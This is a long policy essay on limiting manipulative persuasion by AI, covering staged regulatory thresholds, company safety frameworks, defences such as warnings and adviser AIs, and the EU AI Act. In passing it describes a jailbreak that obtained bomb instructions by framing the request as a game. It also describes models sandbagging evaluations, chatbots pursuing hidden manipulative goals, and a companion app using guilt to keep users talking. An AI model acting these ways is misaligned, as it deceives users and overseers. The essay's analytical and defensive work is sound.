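A narrow truthfulness rule would forbid an AI from making statements that it could have recognised as probably false. A broad rule would also forbid misleading people with true statements. Burtell and Woodside consider the broad rule more desirable and the narrow one more feasible. The narrow rule would allow the recruiter's chatbot to tell a lonely nurse, truthfully, about the friendly team and leave out the night shifts. Training for honesty could also backfire if it led a model to hold false beliefs or made the model harder to inspect for lies.

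The last possibility is to rely on liability and consumer law. When Burtell and Woodside wrote, they knew of no major liability case over AI that had succeeded. American regulators ignore "puffery", such as an advertiser's claim that its product is the best ever, presumably because customers see through it. Customers may take the same claim seriously from an AI assistant they trust. Lawsuits also require a plaintiff who feels wronged, so they are a poor remedy when someone has come to welcome the change in their motives.

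Burtell and Woodside conclude that none of the four is completely effective. Another weakness is that all four treat a clumsy chatbot and an overwhelmingly persuasive one the same way.

*Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, by law professor Martin Skladany, proposes acting earlier, when developers choose the training data. His "datarails" would ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from that data, including work on loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain), herd behaviour, and how time pressure and rewards affect decisions. Skladany argues that filters on a model's output lead to an endless contest with people who find ways around them. One hacker got bomb-making instructions from ChatGPT by telling it they were playing a game. Reviewing a data set before training is simpler than anticipating every such trick.

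To enforce the ban, developers would document what they had excluded and disclose a random sample of their data. Governments would try to extract the banned knowledge from finished models and could pay bounties to outside hackers who succeeded. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, and for specialised teaching tools kept separate from other AI systems and the internet. He accepts that a model might infer human weaknesses from ordinary writing, but thinks developers should still exclude the research.

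That concession weakens Skladany's proposal more than he acknowledges. Novels, sales scripts and millions of online arguments show how people persuade one another, and a developer could not remove them all without ruining the model. An operator could also paste a handbook of manipulation into the model's instructions. A model that has never read about manipulation may also be worse at warning people of it. Skladany cites China's success in scrubbing discussion of Tiananmen Square from its internet as proof that large-scale removal is feasible, but the example also shows that a government can use a list of forbidden knowledge for censorship. Researchers could test the idea cheaply by training two small models, one with the research and one without, and running the same persuasion trial on both. Until someone does, it is reasonable to experiment with datarails, but they would be a weak main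 defence.

### Choosing the trigger

The most obvious trigger for a limit is a model's score on a persuasion test, because a company can measure it before release. But the score doesn't reflect who will use the model or for what. A limit based on purpose would apply whenever an operator sets a system to change people's views or desires. This would cover misuse of weak models. Operators can lie about their purpose, however, so inspectors would need to see the system's instructions and what its training rewards.

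A trigger based on audience would protect children, patients, prisoners and others who cannot easily refuse, and whom most trials leave out. But a company would have to find out who its users are, and it could use that information to exploit them. A trigger based on duration is easier to check, since the software can count hours and weeks. It would catch slow changes to people's minds, but it would also apply to language tutors, because people use them for a long time.

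These triggers are more useful in combination. The score can determine a model's stage, while purpose, audience and duration determine which uses the stage restricts. The model behind the overtime coach may be no more persuasive than a canvasser, but its use should still be restricted because the firm uses it over months to change what workers want, while they depend on the firm for their wages.

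### Choosing what to restrict

| Restriction | What a persuader loses | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and length of replies | More claims than anyone can check | Quick, full answers |
| Personal profiling | Knowledge of debts, fears and illness | Advice that fits their circumstances |
| Memory between sessions | A relationship that deepens over months | Continuity in tutoring or therapy |
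| Voice and likeness | The trust people place in a familiar face or voice | Easier use for people who struggle to read |
| Political or commercial use | The most profitable uses | Cheap campaigning for small charities and parties |
| Access to the model | The chance to retrain it or remove its limits | Independent research and competition |

The evidence is strongest for limiting speed and length, since limiting both together erased the AI's lead over coached debaters. But these limits would greatly inconvenience other users, since a 600-word answer to a homework question would take nearly 18 minutes at those debaters' pace. They should apply only when an AI is arguing for something its operator has chosen.

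Restricting personal profiles would probably make a political chatbot only slightly less persuasive, because personalisation added little in the opinion trials. The case for restricting them is stronger in fraud, where criminals want to find out who is lonely and has savings. The concern about voice and likeness is that they help AI gain trust. Burtell and Woodside note that people use body language and manner of speech to decide whom to trust, and that a program has neither. A video avatar can imitate both, so the text-based trials may understate how persuasive it could be.

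OpenAI already forbids political campaigning and lobbying with its tools. Such bans are hard to apply in borderline cases, such as a housing charity that asks for donations and also wants a new law. Restrictions on access matter most, because anyone who holds a copy of the model can switch off the other restrictions.

### Existing company and EU thresholds

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. The company kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published on 17 April 2026. A model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)" if it can manipulate people well enough "to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as they interact with it, and if this could reasonably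 result in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind does not quantify either condition.

The company sets an "alert threshold" slightly below the level to warn it before a model gets there. Once a model reaches the level, staff must write a safety case, an argument with evidence that they have reduced the risk enough, and a governance body must accept it before any general release. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to stop insiders and well-funded criminal groups from stealing them. Google DeepMind decided against stricter security because it expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This expectation conflicts with the argument for early limits, which is that manipulation could weaken the society that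 is supposed to respond.

In the same version, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for some other dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, to catch harm that is significant but not severe. It added none for manipulation, so a model that could reliably change the motives of one firm's employees might never reach the threshold.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers following the code must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting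 large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This description fits elections better than workplaces. The chapter covers models but not the products other firms build on them, such as the overtime coach.

The code lets each company write its own thresholds, within certain requirements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of their models has reached, and estimate when a model will pass the highest. They must add safety margins for abilities their tests may have missed, and may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the code's mention of manipulation but called its treatment of democratic risks too vague, particularly on elections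 and civic participation.

OpenAI's 2023 rules included a staged scheme for persuasion. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the top level, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium", the second of four levels, by April 2025. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion altogether that month.

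OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe danger is one that could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

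OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework drew mixed reactions. Mowshowitz considered its inclusion one of the best features of the old rules, and objected that it had not even made the list of dangers for further research. Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that dropping it seemed right. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI is right that persuasion seldom kills thousands of people at once, but counting deaths and dollars would miss the harm to a population that has been made to want something else. Such a change would be slow, but could still meet the last criterion by being impossible to remedy.

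OpenAI addressed harmful manipulation again in May 2026, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules. The document sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is plausible for influence operations, which leave patterns across many accounts, but less so for slow changes of motive, which users may never report. This position is also hard to reconcile with a code that asks for measurable tiers.

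OpenAI may soon replace its 2025 rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that the company was preparing another version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in which the company rated its Astra model for cyber risk on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 text.

### An illustrative three-stage schedule

The schedule below illustrates how measured limits could work. No government or company has adopted it, and its numbers are starting points for debate. Its comparisons with humans come from the persuasion trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. In every trial, testers would use the most persuasive version of the model they could make, and the company would be judged on the upper end of the margin of error.

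| | Stage 1: trained-human level | Stage 2: reliably above the best humans in trials | Stage 3: able to change lasting motives in most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The top of the margin for the AI's shift reaches the professional canvassers' average | The top of the margin for the AI's lead over elite debaters reaches 2 points | The top of the margin for the share of people changed reaches 25% |
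| Restrictions | Notice of the AI, its operator and its aim; no use of illness, debt or loneliness to persuade; no targeting of children, patients, prisoners or employees | Stage 1, plus caps on speed and length, no memory or profile, and no human voice or likeness when the AI argues for its operator's aim; no one-to-one political campaigning; no public release of the weights | No general access; only approved research and treatment, with the strictest grade of consent; no use by employers, parties or governments on the public |
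| Who decides | The company, with a regulator auditing its tests | An independent regulator, using trials that the company does not run | A panel from several institutions, none of which uses the system |
| Evidence to loosen | Repeated trials below the trigger, or proof that a restriction has no protective effect | Two independent trials in which the lead stays below the trigger while skilled attackers try to defeat the defences | Two independent motive trials below the trigger, each with a one-year follow-up, plus defences that have survived attack |

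Any lead above 2 points counts as reliable for stage 2. This 2-point allowance keeps a model from moving up just because one group of debaters was slightly weaker than another. Suppose a trial finds a lead of 1 point, with a margin of error of 1.5 points either way. The upper end of that range is 2.5, so the model enters stage 2. If the company pays for a trial four times as large, the margin halves to 0.75. With the same lead, the upper end falls to 1.75 and the model stays in stage 1.

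On this schedule, the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested are already in stage 2 for text conversations about policy. They led the coached debaters by 4.1 points with a margin of error of 1.5, so the low end of the estimate is 2.6. When the researchers limited speed and length, the lead was zero with a margin of 1.7, which is under the stage 2 trigger. A regulator could treat a product with those limits built in as stage 1 if its operator could not remove them.

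The regulator should run the same comparisons for donations and health choices and use the highest result, because success in one field does not predict success in another. It should also be careful about who counts as the "best humans". Linch's examples of peak ability include Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy. Neither had to win over strangers in 15-minute text chats, so a model can outperform the champions in a trial and still be well short of extreme persuasion.

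Stage 3 requires a trial of motives, such as the twelve-week one in which an AI tries to give people a harmless new interest. Imagine that a month after the program stops, 29% of the AI group have a strong new interest, against 5% of the comparison group. With 1,600 people in each group, the 24-point difference has a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{1600} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1600}} \approx 0.025$$

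or about 2.5 points. The top of the margin is 26.5%, so the restrictions apply.

"Most people" would normally mean more than half. The trigger is lower because the first results take about four months to arrive and the follow-up takes another year, during which the company may release several stronger models. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve the same purpose. The early result should be enough to impose stage 3, which should stay in place at least until the follow-up results arrive.

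The system under review could also persuade the members of the stage 3 panel, so they should never talk to it or receive summaries it wrote. They should base their decision on trial data collected by independent staff, and publish their reasons.

Restrictions in stages 1 and 2 should lapse after two years unless the regulator renews them with new evidence. This guards against officials who want to keep their power. Stage 3 restrictions should continue until the panel lifts them, because by that stage a persuasive AI might be able to talk a legislature into letting them lapse. This gives the panel a great deal of power, so a court should be able to review its decisions and replace members who have a stake in the result.

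### How the schedule could fail

Tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a finished model. For example, a model might shift opinions by 5 points in the version on sale, less than the canvassers' 6.9. Further training that raised its effect by 51%, the largest gain in the 2025 *Science* study, would increase the shift to about 7.6 points and put the model in stage 1. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticised the company on X for no longer requiring safety tests of models that have had such extra training. A model may also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, which is called sandbagging and which OpenAI lists as a subject for research. Testers can compare trial results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, but they can never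 rule out that they have missed something.

Most of the restrictions can't be enforced on an open-weight model once a company releases it, because anyone can download it and decide how fast it replies, what it remembers and whose voice it uses. In 2023, Burtell and Woodside estimated that renting enough computing power to run an open model the size of GPT-3 cost less than $20 an hour. Theft has the same result, and a thief can copy a model over the internet, unlike centrifuges or uranium. A regulator should therefore judge an open model before release by what someone determined to misuse it could turn it into over the next few years. This would keep some useful models from independent researchers, who would need supervised access instead.

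Persuasion can also stay below the threshold and add up. Imagine that a daily assistant moves someone's opinion by 0.3 points in each conversation. A trial without adjustment for earlier ratings would need about 70,000 people per group to detect such a small effect. If 2% of the accumulated shift faded each day, the total would keep growing until the daily gain and the daily loss were equal, at

$$\frac{0.3}{0.02} = 15 \text{ points}$$

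This is more than the AI achieved in the debating trials, and would last as long as the conversations continued. A fading rate of 2% a day is not too low, because the shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded more slowly than that, if it faded steadily.

Still, the calculation assumes that every nudge works as well as the one before, and the quiet arguments in the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues had very little effect. An employer who sets the subject every morning would have a better chance of changing people's minds. The schedule should therefore limit the total change from a person's starting point as well as the effect of one conversation. It should also count the combined effect of all the systems one operator uses, because a firm could otherwise divide the persuasion between a coach, a newsletter and a meeting assistant.

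Exemptions may do the most damage, because the people best placed to misuse persuasion are also the best placed to obtain them. Google DeepMind's review of safeguards against misuse covers releases outside the company. For insiders, the company relies on background checks and access controls. A government could claim an exemption for national security, and a large employer might buy a private version, arguing that the public cannot use it. Each would then have a stronger tool than the people it was trying to influence.

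Some exemptions are necessary, since researchers cannot test a defence against extreme persuasion without a system capable of it. Each exemption should cover a named project for a fixed time and require logs that an outside inspector can read. The number of exemptions in force should be public. No exemption should allow anyone to use a restricted system on people who have not consented. A determined government could still do so, but it would have to break the law rather than rely on an exemption written for it.

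## Defences precise enough to replace broad limits

Capping an AI's reply speed hinders honest advisers as much as swindlers, and removing its memory hinders good tutors as well as AIs that feign friendship. The three-stage schedule would loosen such restrictions once tested defences are available. Those defences must stop manipulation while still letting rational persuasion change people's minds. A program that made its users impossible to persuade would have saved Grant his $70,000, but it would also prevent a man who fears his neighbours from accepting evidence that they are harmless.

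### Misses and false alarms

A defence misses when it lets manipulation through, and raises a false alarm when it flags or disrupts an honest conversation. Its designer can always lower one error rate by raising the other, for instance by flagging everything. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) therefore want developers of defences against impersonation to report both the share of attacks that a defence prevents and the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. They count an attack as prevented only if the victim never does what the attacker wants, so a correct warning does not count if it comes after the victim has sent money.

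False alarms matter more than their rate suggests, because most conversations are honest. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

A user who gets eleven false alarms for every true one will soon stop reading them. To make half the alarms correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.09%. Alternatively, the designer could use the unchanged detector where manipulation is common. If one conversation in ten were manipulative, as might be true of conversations with strangers who bring up investments, 91% of its alarms would be correct.

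Tests of existing detectors show the same problem. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), language models checked other models' answers for hidden manipulation. As manipulation became rarer, a smaller share of their alarms were correct, even when they were told which kind to look for. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports 5 false alarms (6.6%) in 76 harmless conversations that resembled scams, such as genuine bank alerts and recruiters' messages. With so few conversations, the true rate could be as high as 14.5%.

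### Labels

The easiest defence to implement is a notice that a message comes from an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Earlier results had conflicted. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, though people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because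 of it.

Telling people what an AI is trying to do has worked better than telling them only that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat briefly with an AI that argued for one of 60 policies. About a third saw no label, and another third saw the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label with a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the plain label and 6.3 with the instructions. The plain label didn't reduce the chatbot's influence, probably because 98–99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

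It is less clear how precise this defence is. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so some of the lost 6 points may have come from people discounting sound arguments. Participants who saw the instructions also thought worse of the campaign and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest health campaign that disclosed its aim might suffer the same way. A dishonest operator could write a false disclosure, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also expect the effect to weaken as people get used to the notices.

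Disclosure did much less in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. A sponsored book was chosen by 22.4% of people using a search page that ranked those books near the top, and by 61.2% of people using a chatbot instructed to promote them. With a "Sponsored" label and an advance warning about the chatbot, the figure was 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people can argue back about a policy but have little reason to prefer one unfamiliar book to another. A "Sponsored" label is also less alarming than an order to hide a goal.

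### Warnings about tactics as they appear

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that points out manipulation during the conversation. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others got a compulsory notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. They also saw tags under the manipulative replies that labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained the tactic and named the motive it might serve. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with the warnings.

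That is a large reduction, but the interface took its warnings from a plan of tactics that the AI made before writing each reply, and a real product would not have that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model agreed with them barely more often than chance. Both groups also talked to a manipulative AI, so the trial did not test whether the warnings would make people reject good advice too.

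*AI Watchdog* describes a smaller trial with a detector that read only the conversation. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten points, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. In one version, when the detector flagged possible manipulation, an animated dog barked and the user saw a question they could dismiss. People who got these warnings followed 53.7% of the steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% in the control group. Only 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of the control group. Making users type an answer before they could continue did not improve the result. However, each group had only 30 people, and the detector wrongly flagged about four of the 18 messages that the researchers had scripted as harmless.

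Awareness of manipulation and resistance to it did not reliably occur together. The dog's warnings changed people's choices, yet these people reported no more manipulation than the control group did. In the bookshop experiment, people who saw the label scored about twice as high as those who didn't when asked which books the chatbot had promoted, but they chose almost as many of them. In the trials by Smith and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, awareness rose and the effect fell. A regulator who judged defences only by asking users whether they had noticed manipulation could therefore approve a useless defence or reject a good one.

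### Training people in advance

Inoculation training gives people weakened examples of manipulation so that they can resist it later. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which the resistance extended to arguments the training had not covered. It also describes a campaign that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users 90-second videos about tactics such as scapegoating. Most of this research concerns fixed messages rather than conversations. Recognising a tactic also may not improve judgment. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies in which training against emotional manipulation helped people identify it but not tell true claims from false ones, unless they were also reminded about accuracy. In *AI Watchdog*'s own trial, advance briefings lowered compliance to about 60%, but the reduction was not quite statistically significant.

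A brief warning did better in a larger test. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans across two experiments talked about politics with an AI that usually argued against their view. Some first read that chatbots can have motives other than accuracy and may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced how much their attitudes changed by about 48% without significantly lowering their trust in AI. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

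Such a warning doesn't depend on an operator's honesty. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it also weakens helpful persuasion, and halving an AI's ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories would be a serious drawback. Teaching people to recognise flattery or scapegoating is also of limited use against an AI that persuades by making more factual claims than they can check.

### A personal AI adviser

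People could instead have their own AI watch the conversation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which folders to share with a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. Some participants also had an adviser, a second and weaker AI that read the conversation and sent them private messages when it suspected manipulation, but could not block anything. The first AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the adviser and 30.4% with it.

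This trial also found that honest AIs got people to the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when the adviser was present. In the hiring task, the adviser sometimes mistook a fair discussion of two candidates for steering. In the investment task, it encouraged some people's worries about the worst case. People who refused to share a whole folder with the honest coding assistant usually offered it a single file instead, so not every change was a loss.

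Half of the decisions in the trial involved a hidden goal, and the balance looks worse when manipulation is rare. The adviser prevented 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and caused 8.6 per 100 honest ones. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, it does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative. At 1 in 1,000, a manipulated decision would have to cost about

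$$\frac{0.086 \times 999}{0.35} \approx 245$$

times as much as a mistake that the adviser causes. That could easily be true of a loss like Grant's. At $70,000 per victim, the adviser would be worthwhile as long as each mistake it caused cost less than about $285. It would not be worthwhile in a chat about what to cook, so a good adviser should stay quiet until someone is about to move money, leave a job or break with their family.

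The adviser may not need to be as capable as the AI it watches. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played the users. Manipulators achieved their hidden goals in 34.7% of cases without an adviser, 13.5% with an adviser no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. A regulator might therefore approve an older model that experts have had time to examine. But the simulated users were a poor guide to how real people decide, and the manipulators were tasked only with winning over the user, not with fooling the adviser.

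### The adviser's power over its user

An adviser that reads all of someone's conversations could become better at changing their mind than the systems it guards against, because it learns what the person worries about, talks to them in private and decides whom they should distrust. An assistant that can also act for its owner has even more power. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes one that can read its owner's chat history and payment password, and is instructed to check suspicious requests with people in the owner's address book before acting. Whoever controlled it could empty the account, or spend a year persuading the owner not to trust a daughter who asks questions about it.

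The first protection is to get the adviser from an independent supplier that earns nothing from what the user decides. This excludes the company whose chatbot the adviser watches, the user's employer and any firm that sells advertising. Users could pay for the service themselves, or a public fund could pay whichever supplier they chose. A government that chose the supplier would gain the same power over users. Running the adviser on the user's own device would also keep conversations private. *AI Watchdog* recommends openly available models for this purpose, although its prototype ran on the researchers' server.

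Auditors could test the adviser with planted conversations, for example by attributing the same argument to a union and to an employer and checking whether the adviser is more suspicious of one. They would have to repeat the test after every update. Short tests are unlikely to reveal slow persuasion of one user, so the supplier should also limit what the adviser can do, for instance by letting it comment only on the current conversation and preventing it from keeping a long-term profile of the user. Limiting it to a fixed warning would be safer still, but the simulations suggest that specific advice protects people better.

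Several advisers from different suppliers could check one another. Suppose that three advisers each catch 90% of manipulative conversations and wrongly flag 1% of honest ones, and the user sees a warning only if at least two agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch about 97% and wrongly flag about 0.03%. With 1 manipulative conversation in 1,000, about 77% of the warnings would be right, compared with 8% for a single adviser. No supplier could raise or suppress a warning alone. But AI models learn from similar data and often make similar mistakes. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would cost more than one adviser and still only 8% of the warnings would be right.

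### Models trained not to manipulate

Training a model not to manipulate people would prevent the harm without relying on users to notice it. But current models can easily be instructed to steer people. All five models in the bookshop experiment promoted the sponsored books about equally well. When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and few could identify what the chatbot had promoted.

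Values may take hold better if developers introduce them early in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of principles, to about a tenth of a model's training documents. Models trained on these reflections from the start followed the principles better than models given them only near the end. They also made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, and this advantage grew from about 4 points to 19 with a larger model and more text. But the larger model was still tiny by commercial standards, and the tests covered dilemmas and harmful requests, not attempts to manipulate a user.

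Developers would also need reliable examples of manipulation to train against, but the researchers who labelled replies for Smith and colleagues often disagreed. A model trained on doubtful labels might avoid all emotional language, which would make it a poor therapist, or learn to manipulate in ways the labels don't cover. Further training can also erode a model's values, so this defence would work best against an employer or fraudster who uses a model through the developer's service, and badly against someone who has their own copy and can retrain it.

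### Waiting periods and trusted people

A pause before a large transfer, or a call to someone the person trusts, can work even if nobody recognises the manipulation. Ho and colleagues describe an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the target tested the caller on something both should have known. In a 2026 case in Japan, a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew after learning that in-person attendance was compulsory. Neither check depended on how convincing the fake was, so better AI would not necessarily defeat it. Such checks also delay honest people, so they should apply mainly to rare decisions that are hard to reverse.

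The effects of a short conversation with an AI sometimes last for weeks, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, so a one-day pause helps mainly by giving the person time to consult someone else. That can also fail. Jean Booth kept sending Donnie money despite her friends' warnings, and some trusted people apply the pressure themselves.

### Tests for lifting a limit

A regulator should compare a defence with the limit it would replace. A trial could randomly assign people either to an AI under the existing limit or to an unrestricted AI with the new defence, and give both groups a mixture of manipulative and honest conversations. The defence passes if manipulation succeeds no more often than under the limit and honest help succeeds more often. As elsewhere in the schedule, the regulator should use the unfavourable end of the margin of error. The defence should also meet these conditions:

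1. It sees only what it would see in normal use, not the manipulator's private plan. Testers report what share of its alarms would be right at the actual rate of manipulation. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest conversations without a single false alarm.
2. It changes what people do, such as where they put their money. For limits on changing motives, it also has to work in a trial that lasts months and measures what people want afterwards.
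3. It survives skilled attackers who know how it works and can try to deceive the adviser as well as the user.
4. It still works after months of daily use, when people have had time to get into the habit of dismissing warnings.
5. It protects people who are lonely, ill, old or in debt, with separate results for each group. A good average could hide a failure among those whom misusers are most likely to target.
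6. Nobody who profits from users' decisions controls it, outside auditors can inspect it, and users can change supplier without losing protection.

No defence has passed all of these tests. The personal adviser has the best evidence, because its trial measured both kinds of error, but that trial involved 120 people in one session each. The regulator could start by lifting only the restriction the evidence covers. For example, good results in text conversations might justify removing the cap on reply length but not the ban on human voices. If later checks show the defence failing, the restriction should return automatically. The ban on targeting employees should stay even if an adviser passes every test, because the worker with the overtime coach already knows what the coach is for and cannot safely refuse it.

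## What the law already forbids and where it falls short

A regulator can require defences like these only if a law gives it the power. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general ban on manipulation by AI. It forbids harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Elsewhere, people must rely on human rights, laws about brain data and a few new laws on companion chatbots. In the United States, any limit on persuasion must also survive a free-speech challenge.

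### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) applies to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system that meets four conditions:

1. Technique: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Distortion: the aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially.
3. Impaired decision: the technique appreciably weakens the person's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they otherwise would not have.
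4. Harm: the result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each condition. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) notes. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act* says the guidelines bind the Commission unless it can justify departing from them. That matters because the Commission now enforces part of the Act.

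The EU AI Act's ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate. The original proposal required intent and covered only subliminal techniques, but lawmakers widened it on both points, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission therefore includes systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data or from the rewards used in training, and cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues in support. The ban does not apply if the manipulation was incidental and the developer had taken suitable precautions.

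The distortion must go beyond a minor influence, but an authority need not prove that it happened, only that the system is capable of causing it. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system targets, but they may consider the particular individual if the manipulation is highly personalised. The ban also protects people who are aware of an influence but cannot resist it.

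Harm is the condition that excludes most cases. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and weighs how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds harms that accumulate over time. The list does not include changed motives. The worker with the overtime coach may not be ill, and may even earn more. Her lawyer would have to argue that losing her wish to be home by six is itself a psychological harm, but the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

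In one of the European Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission considers this lawful because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it, reasoning that doesn't assess the process used to change people's minds. On Ammann's account, the smokers should at least be able to notice the change and stop it. The Commission's guidelines stress consent elsewhere, such as when someone knowingly agrees to subliminal language lessons, but the smoking example doesn't mention it.

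### Exploited vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act forbids AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only where there is also material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. It does not require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, since the people it protects may already be less able to recognise or resist exploitation.

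The list of vulnerabilities is closed. According to the European Commission, it can cover temporary unemployment, heavy debt and migration status. It leaves out loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. The unemployed nurse talking to a recruiter's chatbot might therefore qualify, while the nurse with a job and no friends in the city would not. She could still rely on the first ban, but someone would have to show that the chatbot manipulated or deceived her. Leaving out loneliness is a large omission, because romance fraudsters and companion apps use it more often than any other vulnerability.

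### A companion that discourages goodbyes

If a companion app's training rewards longer sessions, its character might learn to respond to "goodnight" by pleading that it hates to be alone, even though nobody wrote that line.

The plea probably meets the technique condition, because it uses guilt to override what the user has just decided. It is also deceptive if the program feels nothing. Lack of intent is no defence for a developer that ignored a foreseeable result. A notice that the character is an AI is no defence either, because the user already knows that and feels guilty anyway.

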